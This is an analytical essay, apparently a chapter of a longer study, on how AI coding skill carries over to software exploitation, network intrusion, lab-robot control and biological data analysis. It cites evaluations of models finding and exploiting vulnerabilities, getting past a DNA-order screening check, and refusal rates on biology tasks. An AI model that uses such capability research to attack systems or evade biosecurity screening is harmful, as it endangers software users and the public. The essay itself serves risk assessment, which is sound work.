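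If they are right, a coding score partly measures the persistence and care that an agent would need for any long task, which is some reason to take coding scores seriously outside software. But this gives no reason to think that a model with a high score knows how to grow a virus, which it would have to learn from other training data. The software steps in a hazardous task don't require any such transfer, because the agent uses its programming skill directly.

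### When the skill decides the outcome

Economists have a simple model for work made of many necessary steps. In Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993, which *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) describes, the failure of any one step ruins the whole product. Suppose a hazardous task has five software steps and three others, such as obtaining a material, handling it and getting past a guard. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is

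P = s⁵ × r³

where s is the chance of success at each software step and r the chance at each of the others.

| Chance at each other step | Software steps at 0.7 | Software steps at 0.95 | Software steps at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 56% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 0.5% | 2% | 2.7% |

When the software improves, someone who is good at the other steps goes from probable failure to better-than-even odds, while someone who is bad at them still nearly always fails, even with perfect software. But the improvement from 0.7 to 0.95 multiplies the chance of success by about 4.6 in both rows, and even a 2% chance could matter if a great many people tried.

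Software engineering skill is necessary for this task, because P is zero whenever s is zero. It is sufficient only if the other steps are close to certain or there are no other steps. The bottleneck is the step whose weakness limits success most. In the bottom row, any step at 0.3 is a bottleneck, because making one of them certain would more than triple the overall chance of success, while making one software step certain would raise it by less than half. A skill can therefore be necessary without being the bottleneck. A model that can program helps a group that already employs good programmers much less than it helps a group of chemists who have none.

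The steps may not be independent, because a single misunderstanding can spoil every software step at once. If the five software steps always succeed or fail together, the chance of getting through them is 0.7 instead of 0.17, and the 12% in the table becomes 51%. Multiplying benchmark scores can therefore make a long task look harder than it is. It also leaves out the chance that an agent will later notice an early mistake and go back to fix it. Unnoticed errors make the task look easier than it is, because the agent builds on a step that has already failed.

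The order of the steps can matter too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic model of automation, treats production as a sequence in which AI can take over several neighbouring steps together. An agent can do the five software steps without interruption if they come in a row, but if a laboratory step separates each from the next, someone has to pass the work between the agent and the laboratory. Good software can also remove a difficult step, for example by letting a robot do what would otherwise require a steady hand. People can also choose a different plan, so someone who can't get past a guard will look for one that doesn't involve a guard.

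### The value of another try

The model above gives each step one attempt. If a computer can check the result, an agent can keep trying until the step works, and its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance of success on each attempt. Three attempts at a step with a 0.7 chance raise it to 0.973. Three attempts at each of the five software steps would raise the 12% in the table to 64%, more than the improvement to 0.95 achieved, with no change in the model.

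Retries matter even more when success is rare. At 1% per attempt, 300 independent attempts succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

Real attempts are less independent than this. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave a model 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. It solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. If it had had a 15.9% chance on every problem, 250 attempts would have solved nearly all of them. The model must have had almost no chance on many of the problems, and repetition helps little with those. Brown and colleagues also found that, without an automatic check, the usual ways of picking the best answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

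Physical steps are much harder to repeat. If an experiment takes a week, 300 attempts in a row take nearly six years, unless the laboratory can run many at once. Each attempt also uses up materials, and if a culture doesn't grow, there is no error message to explain why.

When an attack targets people, a failed attempt can make the next one harder. A fraudster who phones a company posing as an employee with a forgotten password can't call 300 times, because the staff will soon recognise the trick. Suppose each call has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of exposing the fraudster and ending the attempt. The chance of success is then 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 17%, even with no limit on the number of calls. Attacks on a live computer network carry the same risk of discovery, which an attacker avoids by practising on a private copy of the software.

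Simulators can make some physical work easier to repeat. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026), researchers had commercial coding agents, including one running GPT-6 Astra, write programs that plan a robot's actions. The agents could try a plan in a simulator, look at images of the result and reset everything after a failure, so a failed plan used up only computing time. With a real robot, an object may slip or weigh more than it did in the simulator, and somebody has to pick it up before the next attempt.

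## From writing software to attacking it

An attacker usually learns how a program works, finds a vulnerability in it, confirms that the flaw is real, writes an exploit, and moves from the first machine to others on the same network. The early stages closely resemble bug fixing, except that the attacker looks for mistakes that would give an outsider control and leaves them unfixed.

### Understanding a program and finding a flaw

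In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and offered it only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives its skill at attacking software as the main reason for the restriction. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested that skill. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, started Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool, and asked the model in one short paragraph to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be, and ran the program to test the guess, adding debugging output when it needed more information. Each agent concentrated on a different file, to keep hundreds of them from finding the same bug. The model had first rated the files from 1 to 5,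 with low ratings for lists of constants and high ones for code that handles data from the internet.

Finding vulnerabilities mostly takes ordinary programming skill, but it also takes the habit of considering inputs that no honest user would send. One flaw that Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The network code checked only one end of a range of numbers that another computer sends, which was usually harmless. A second mistake was in code that could run only if the same number was both below one limit and above a higher one. Mythos Preview worked out that a number far enough out of range would overflow the computer's arithmetic, making both comparisons true and crashing the machine. Normal traffic never contains such a number, so a programmer testing normal behaviour wouldn't see the fault.

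The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Software is much easier to attack when its source code is available. Attackers often have only the binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces, without the names and comments that make a program readable. To understand a binary, they need to know how compilers and processors work, which a web developer may never need to learn. Benchmarks like SWE-bench always supply the source code, so they don't test this knowledge.

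Attackers can also exploit flaws that others have already found. When a developer publishes a fix, the changed code shows where the mistake was, and customers who haven't installed the fix are still exposed. Working backwards from a fix is similar to code review, in which one programmer checks another's changes. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Anthropic tested this on flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel that became public after its models' training data ended, and Mythos Preview produced working exploits in hours instead of the weeks this used to take. Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code, so the Windows part of the test probably also required reading binaries.

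### Confirming the flaw

Many apparent flaws turn out to be harmless or imaginary. For errors in how a program uses memory, a standard tool can check whether a flaw is real by reporting whenever the program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. This gives an attacker the kind of check that unit tests give a programmer. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify. All 112 such bugs that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, reported to the makers of Firefox were real.

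Other flaws, such as the payroll system's faulty approval rule, don't cause a crash. An agent can recognise them only if it knows what the program is for, and programming skill doesn't give it that knowledge.

Someone must also decide how serious each flaw is. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Most of the rest were one level off. This review is slow, and by April checking and repairing flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck for defenders. The company had found thousands of serious flaws, but software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities.

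### Writing an exploit

A crash proves that a flaw exists, but an attacker may not be able to exploit it. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Fuzzers had missed the flaw for years because it appears only when a single video frame has tens of thousands of separately coded pieces, and frames in real videos have a handful. But the flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in software that separates customers' virtual machines on a shared computer, but failed to build a working exploit for it.

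An exploit uses the limited access a flaw provides to make a program do something its developers never intended. It has to work even when the operating system randomizes the layout of memory or restricts access to parts of it. Programming skill helps an agent build an exploit in pieces and find out why a piece failed. The agent also needs to know how memory and processors work at the lowest level, what the defences do, and which techniques other people have used against them. Carlini and colleagues consider exploit writing mostly mechanical because it combines well-understood techniques. In one test, Mythos Preview combined flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user full control of the machine, in under a day and for less than $2,000.

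Exploits also have to be reliable, since an attacker may get only one chance to use them. For one flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, a security researcher who helped create the test, had once discussed the same technique with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about the technique, so the model probably didn't copy it.

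### The April 2026 results beside the coding scores

Carlini and colleagues measured how often Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which was two months older, could turn a set of flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, and Mozilla had fixed them in version 148. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got only as far as controlling the processor's registers another 29 times.

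The 181 successes came from repeated attempts to exploit the same set of flaws, so they don't represent 181 separate weaknesses. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that confines the damage when an attacker takes over part of the browser. Anthropic had called Opus 4.6's two exploits "crude" for this reason, and the same limitation applies to the newer model's successes. In a separate case, however, Mythos Preview combined four flaws in a web browser and escaped the browser's sandboxes.

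The other comparison used about a thousand open-source projects. Each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts outside data. The researchers graded the worst crash from each run, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused between 250 and 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers, one at tier 3, and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest tiers, a little more than twice as many as either older model. It also caused a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all in fully patched software.

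Academic researchers have built two harder tests. In ExploitBench, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw. With the defences on, it must gain as many as it can of 16 successive abilities, the last of which is running arbitrary code. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software, with a two-hour limit and the main defences off. Anthropic ran the Claude models on both tests itself, and the ExploitBench team checked the results and transcripts.

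The online notes *SWE-bench* record the same two models' coding scores from the system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives the CyberGym scores. CyberGym falls between coding and exploit writing because the model is given a description of a known flaw and only has to cause a crash.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% |
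| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 27.1% | 59.0% |
| CyberGym: crashes from known flaws | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| ExploitGym: working exploits for 898 flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: full code execution on 41 flaws | 0 | 21 |
| Firefox 147: successful attempts | 2 | 181 |

Scores on most of the coding tests rose by 10 to 25 percentage points. The CyberGym score rose by a similar amount, though the increase is smaller with the later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6. The number of working exploits rose about tenfold on ExploitGym and far more on Firefox.

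Whether the coding gain looks moderate depends on the unit of measurement. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of problems that the model failed fell by about two-thirds, from 19.2% to 6.1%. A commenter on *Claude Mythos system card preview*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, converted the two scores into time horizons and found a nearly sixfold rise, from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter distrusted this figure because some of the benchmark's problems are faulty and nobody knows the highest score they allow. According to *Section 6*, from the same set of notes as the scores, the coding gain remained after Anthropic tried to filter out memorised answers, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation.

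Kremer's O-ring model suggests how moderate gains could multiply into a large jump in exploits. If an exploit needs ten successful steps in a row, a model that succeeds at each step 66% of the time completes the exploit in 1.6% of attempts, while one that succeeds 84% of the time completes it in 17.5%. Those completion rates are close to the two models' success rates on ExploitGym. The ten steps are invented, so the match isn't evidence that exploits work this way, but the crash results fit the same pattern, with small gains for simple crashes and large ones for complete control. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox also interprets the advance as a threshold effect. Someone watching only SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 would have seen a good model get somewhat better, but not that exploits had gone from almost impossible to routine.

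### Where the ability came from

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software, and that the ability came from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Outsiders can't check this claim by the developer. The system card describes the training data only as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The model certainly learned about attacks from some of this data, because it referred to published walkthroughs in a few tests on older Linux flaws. A model can also practise security without explicit training in it, for instance by repairing memory errors in ordinary programming tasks.

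Even if the statement is accurate, the three improvements it names arrived together in one model. To isolate the effect of coding, a developer could train one copy of a model further on programming and another for the same amount on office work, then test both on exploits. A third copy with extra security training would show what specialised practice adds. Neither Anthropic nor the outside testers ran such an experiment. Programming practice might not help more than office work, since Surge AI found that training on office tasks alone improved a model's programming, and persistence could account for part of the gain in exploits too.

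Some weaker evidence bears on the question. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and was good at finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but it almost never turned them into exploits without help, so ordinary programming skill was not enough at that level. On ExploitBench, only one model besides Mythos Preview achieved full code execution. It did so on 2 of the 41 flaws, and only with a proprietary scaffold. This suggests that the right tools can supplement a model's general ability, though the evidence is only two flaws.

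There is less evidence on security training itself, and it is still unknown whether it adds much to a model that already programs very well. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, getting further through a simulated attack than older models did. The newer base model might explain the whole difference, so a fair test would compare GPT-5.5-Cyber with ordinary GPT-5.5.

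### The dispute over the Mythos claims

Most outsiders couldn't try Mythos Preview, and many were suspicious. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that nobody could tell what role humans had played in the results. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat model announcements as advertising. The AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. After critics called one of his videos alarmist, Rob Wiblin put the odds at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

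Much of this disagreement comes from treating finding flaws and writing exploits as one skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses them separately. For exploits, it combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had said that the two models scored about the same. This was true of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which several of the first comparisons used. Other comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

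The advance in finding flaws is much less clear. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but the new model may not explain the whole increase. Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The security company AISLE claims that some small models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic publicised. This only partly supports LeCun's argument, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a whole project.

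The clearest evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that the model found problems better than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI concludes that older models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area are fewer false alarms and better judgment of severity. Its skill at writing exploits contributes to both, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

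This fits the role that ordinary programming skill plays at each stage. Models that could read code well were already finding flaws in 2025, and the sudden advance came in writing exploits, which also requires building something intricate. The exploit results still depend heavily on tests that Anthropic ran. ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts, which makes undisclosed human help less likely, but nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the Firefox experiment.

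Newer models have continued to improve. CyScenarioBench, a test from the security firm Irregular, counts only attacks that the model completes from start to finish. Mythos Preview completed 29.2%, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, completed 36.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that Mythos 5.1 does at least as well as Mythos 5 on security tests and much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. Anyone may use it to look for flaws in source code, but Anthropic blocks many riskier requests, so one cannot tell from Fable's coding scores whether its users can obtain exploits.

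### Moving through a network

For some targets, a working exploit is the whole attack, so an agent with strong programming skill needs little else. A smart contract, for example, is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to set rules. Anyone who can exploit a flaw in the program can take the money. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues tested models in simulation on 12 contracts whose real exploits became known in 2026. With eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took about $35 million, roughly $15 million more than the next-best model.

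An attack on a company is usually much longer. The first exploit gives the attacker one machine, perhaps a receptionist's laptop, but the valuable data is elsewhere. The attacker has to map the network, find passwords or badly configured accounts, and use them to reach other machines. Programming skill helps the attacker write scripts and read the output of unfamiliar tools. The attacker also needs to know how companies arrange their networks and grant permissions, which is closer to a system administrator's job than a programmer's.

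The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this stage on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of vulnerable machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Its seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, so its advantage came mostly from the runs in which it got past the difficult middle of the attack.

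Mythos Preview initially failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the computer network before it reached the equipment, so the failure showed little about its knowledge of industrial systems. About a month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3. AISI also found that the length of self-contained security tasks models can do was doubling about as fast as METR's measure for software.

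Both ranges are easier than a real company's network. AISI gives the agent its initial access, nobody is defending the machines, and there is no penalty for setting off a security alert. The risk of detection matters most in long attacks. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 3% chance of alerting someone who then shut the attacker out. An agent that never made a technical mistake would still finish only 38% of the time. With a 10% chance per step, it would finish 3% of the time. Avoiding notice requires knowing what defenders monitor and what normal activity looks like, and sometimes waiting for days. Neither coding benchmarks nor AISI's ranges reward any of this. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, and it is building ranges with active defences.

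In all these tests, researchers chose the target. A criminal has to decide which company has data worth stealing and would pay to get it back, and a government has to decide which foreign network is worth the political risk. Anthropic's ranking of files in a program doesn't require this kind of judgment about the world outside the program. But a person with a grudge already has a target, and someone who will accept any victim can scan the internet for machines with a known flaw.

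### Novices with a chatbot and novices with an agent

If most would-be attackers are held back by a lack of programming skill, a model that programs for them should let them succeed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this idea, which the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND divided 157 people into two groups, one with AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and the other without, and asked them to carry out three complete attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimates of uplift weren't statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

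The models helped novices mainly with the first questions in each attack, by explaining the basics and perhaps encouraging them to continue. Refusals also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group had to ask at least three more times.

RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code with the publicly available Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People with chatbots had been given up to eight hours. The prompts to the agents contained no real security knowledge, and the person in charge did little except deal with processes that had stopped responding.

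Sperisen and colleagues used newer models and also had them act on their own instead of advising a person. A novice with a chatbot has to copy each command, notice what went wrong and describe it accurately, while an agent reads the error message and tries again, as it would when repairing software. Acting on their own could by itself explain much of the models' improvement, but measuring its effect would require a trial with old and new models in both roles. The follow-up may also have made the agents look faster than they were, because at least one model took advantage of changes that a different model had left on the target machine.

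Opus 4.6 solved all of RAND's challenges, which had vulnerable, undefended targets, although it had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts at Firefox, one of the most carefully examined programs in the world. Attackers need exploits like those Mythos Preview wrote to break into a well-maintained system. But two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they could already get most of the skill needed to attack unpatched machines from a public programming tool.

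## Controlling laboratory robots and analysing biological data

Software engineering skill is useful at two stages of biology work. Before an experiment, an agent can write the program that a laboratory robot follows, and afterwards it can write the programs that analyse the data. The work also depends on liquids, living cells and people who can handle them, whereas an agent attacking a server can reach everything it needs through a network connection.

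Language models first controlled chemistry equipment in 2023. Coscientist used GPT-4 to plan reactions and write Python code for a liquid-handling robot that carried out the reactions. ChemCrow gave GPT-4 a set of chemistry tools and a built-in safety check. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) classes both as controlled physical experiments, which show that a system can work with the apparatus its builders describe. Such experiments provide little evidence about repeated unsupervised runs, rare accidents, or whether the system would work on other instruments. Most of the evidence from 2026 has the same limits.

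### From a written protocol to a measurement

Biologists write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for experiments, for readers who already have laboratory experience. The Bradford assay, for example, is a routine test of how much protein a sample contains. A dye changes colour on contact with protein, and an instrument measures the change. The protocol needs only a few sentences to tell the reader to put the samples in the wells of a plastic plate, add the dye, shake the plate, wait ten minutes and read it with the instrument.

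A liquid-handling robot needs far more detailed instructions. The script must specify each step in which the robot moves a pipette over a tray called the deck, picks up a disposable tip, draws up some liquid and releases it somewhere else. A model works out the volumes and positions and writes the script, usually in Python, using functions that the robot's maker supplies. The maker's simulator then runs the script without moving anything. If the script names a plate that isn't in the maker's library, the simulator stops with an error message, and the model corrects the name and tries again, just as an agent does when fixing a bug. Once the script runs without errors, a person loads the plates and liquids, the robot does its work, and an instrument measures the result.

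*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three programs that translates written protocols into robot commands. One language model turns the protocol into a structured list and separates the robot's steps from the user's. Ordinary software with fixed rules then converts the robot's steps into commands. For example, it converts an instruction to wash the plate four times into 34 commands. Another language model compares the commands with the original protocol and sends back corrections.

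The team tested the system on 30 protocols for ELISA, a family of tests that use antibodies to detect a substance. With GPT-5 reading the protocols, the system's uncorrected output scored 99.8% against a version prepared by experts. When GPT-5 also wrote the robot's commands, without the fixed rules, accuracy fell and the translation took longer. Most of the errors concerned pipette tips, positions on the deck and the order of steps. People who know the machine can therefore write the rules once, after which a model's accuracy in reading protocols matters more than its programming skill.

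Accuracy also depended on which model did the checking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the accuracy of two weaker models from about 40% to between 70% and 80%. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick approved faulty translations too readily and barely improved accuracy.

Choi and colleagues then had the robot run a Bradford assay on five batches of blood serum, and the translation needed no correction. The assay converts colour into concentration using standards, which are samples of known concentration and here ranged from 5 to 25 micrograms of protein per millilitre. The researchers had diluted the serum to bring it within this range, but the five results were between 2.2 and 4.5. All five are below the weakest standard, so they depend on extending the calibration line beyond the range of the standards. A biologist would normally dilute the serum less and repeat the run. No simulator would have reported an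 error, because every command was valid.

*AEGIS* (2026), which describes a checker for robot scripts, gives other examples of rules that a valid script can break. The robot must change tips between a DNA sample and the control that should contain none, or traces of DNA will get into the control and spoil the test. It must also mix the liquid after each dilution in a series. None of the script-writing systems that *AEGIS* reviews enforces such rules. One of them, LabscriptAI, helped 53 teams make 298 variants of a fluorescent protein, but its own 55-task benchmark tests only whether it can produce scripts that run. *PRISM* (2026) checked for biological errors as well as faulty formatting when it had five models write robot steps for copying DNA and staining cells. Several agents with separate roles produced more accurate protocols than a single agent did.

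### ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with human experts on three tasks that combine biology and programming. In Fragment Design, the agent divides a DNA sequence into shorter pieces that a company could manufacture and a laboratory could join. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes a script that makes a fairly cheap robot, the Opentrons OT-2, join pieces of DNA by Gibson assembly, a standard method. Screening Evasion tests whether an agent could get a DNA order past the checks that manufacturers use to catch dangerous sequences. The researchers withheld this task's prompt for safety reasons.

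Each model attempted each task ten times, with access to Python and a command line. A program graded the answers, giving partial credit for each criterion met. The experts had used Python for at least two years and had a PhD in a relevant field of biology or equivalent experience. They could take up to five hours per task and spent 175 hours in total.

| Model | Fragment Design | Share of Fragment Design refused | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
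|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 | 52% | no score | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 50% | refused all | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 58% | refused all | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0% | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 28% | refused all | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 1% | 0.44 | 0.73 |
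| Human experts (mean) | 0.33 | n/a | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Every model beat the experts' average on every task it was scored on, and two wrote a perfect robot script all ten times. However, the experts were at a disadvantage because biologists usually design DNA fragments with a dedicated web tool or by hand, not in Python. Liu and colleagues' percentiles imply that five of the 12 experts scored about 0.75 or more on Fragment Design. Since the mean was 0.33, the other seven must have scored close to zero. The average therefore combines people who could do the task in code with people who mostly couldn't.

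The experts also had an older version of the robot prompt, which contained more hints about the biology but lacked the agents' instruction to test the script in the simulator and fix any errors. The comparison is better evidence that models can outdo biologists at programming than that they know more biology.

Liu and colleagues left refused samples out of the scores, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 has a perfect score on Fragment Design but refused 58% of the samples. If refusals count as failures, its score falls to 0.42, while Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.6 fall to about 0.35, roughly the experts' level. These lower scores better reflect what an ordinary user would get. The higher scores are closer to what the models could do if someone got around their safeguards, though the samples a model agrees to answer may not be typical.

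A model's rank on Screening Evasion depends partly on how willing it is to answer. Three models refused every sample and Opus 4 refused about 90%, so the test can't measure how capable these four models are. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which refused nothing, had the best score, 0.78.

### Three DNA assemblies

Liu and colleagues also tested a model's scripts in a real laboratory. They had o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, write scripts for an Opentrons Flex, another robot from the same maker. The robot had to join a harmless test piece of DNA from a commercial kit to a standard carrier. Sequencing of the finished DNA confirmed that the robot succeeded in all three experiments.

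A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions and photographs of the deck, and told it which wells held which liquids and how concentrated the DNA was. The model calculated the volumes and wrote all the code. The assistant loaded each script and passed on any error message word for word. The robot's work ended once the DNA was joined, and the DNA still had to go into bacteria for copying before a company could sequence it.

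The most common errors were wrong names for plates and wrong commands for the robot's gripper, which the model consistently corrected in one iteration. Such errors are among the easiest to fix, because the error message identifies the faulty name, the robot's maker publishes the correct ones, and changing a name rarely affects the rest of the script. A wrong volume would produce no error message if it was one the robot could handle.

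Surprisingly, the success rate was higher in the laboratory than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model didn't always check its work thoroughly in the simulator, whereas the assistant kept running each script until it had no errors. If so, the assistant contributed persistence more than knowledge, and a better scaffold could do the same. But the two tests used different robots and defined success differently. The simulation scorer checked the volumes, while in the laboratory the DNA only had to join correctly, which can happen even when the volumes are slightly off. The laboratory result also rests on only three successes, and a procedure that works 37% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

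### A robot arm in an ordinary laboratory

Liquid-handling robots work on a deck where the programmer knows every position in advance. In *WetRobo*, Oikawa, Endo and colleagues (2026) worked in a less orderly setting, connecting a robot arm to Codex, OpenAI's current programming tool, which shares its name with the 2021 model. They gave Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, one-sentence instructions to lift the lid of a dish, remove a bottle cap and open an incubator door.

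A gripper that closes on empty air doesn't produce an error message, so the agent had to build its own checks. To grip the bottle cap in one laboratory, it moved the arm slightly in each direction and compared photographs to learn how each movement changed the picture. Its first three attempts missed, which it could tell because the jaws closed as far as the program had commanded. After the agent turned the arm and lined it up again, the jaws stopped early, which meant they were holding something. The agent then added a twisting motion to its program and lifted the cap.

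The agent achieved its first successful grip after 49 minutes in one laboratory and 62 minutes in another, where the gripper, cameras and lighting were different. It wrote different programs for the two laboratories. For comparison, the researchers trained a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements, on 25 demonstrations from one of the laboratories. The model succeeded in that laboratory but failed in the other.

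Opening the door was harder. In one laboratory, the agent revised its program through ten phases and found along the way that shadows were a poor guide to the door's angle, so it switched to depth measurements. Once it had a working program, it could open the door again in under three and a half minutes. In the other laboratory, it couldn't line up the gripper reliably and stopped with the door still closed.

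Oikawa and colleagues tested each adaptation only once in each laboratory, with a single model, and the lid slipped after the agent lifted it. Looking after a cell culture involves many more movements than these three, some of them with open containers. Still, the agent did this work by writing and repairing programs, without any training on the robot, which is good evidence that software engineering skill can extend to physical equipment.

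### Programming errors and biological errors in data analysis

Once an instrument has produced data, analysing it is again a programming task. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a version of the original BixBench, a widely used test of this work, with 54 sets of real analyses. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to whole studies. In each of its 20 tasks, the agent receives a research goal, the methods to use and the raw data from a published study, 67 gigabytes on average, and must reproduce the study's result files. The tasks have 138 result files in total.

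The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced an average of 48% of the files closely enough to preserve their main biological meaning. Three others were within two percentage points. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. Models had the most trouble with large amounts of data, scoring an average of 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes.

Koch and colleagues had another model label what went wrong in each attempt. The programming errors included failing to install a necessary tool, stopping before all the files were ready, and repeating a failing command without finding out why. This last error was about 2.2 times as common in the lowest-scoring attempts as in all attempts. Choosing the wrong settings for the right method was less common in the lowest-scoring attempts, probably because an agent has to get fairly far before it can make that mistake. As models become better programmers,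 errors of scientific judgement should therefore make up a larger share of their failures.

Some low scores have little to do with either kind of skill. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41 overall, largely because it did not follow the required file format in three tasks, in one case by renaming columns. Without those tasks, it would have scored almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

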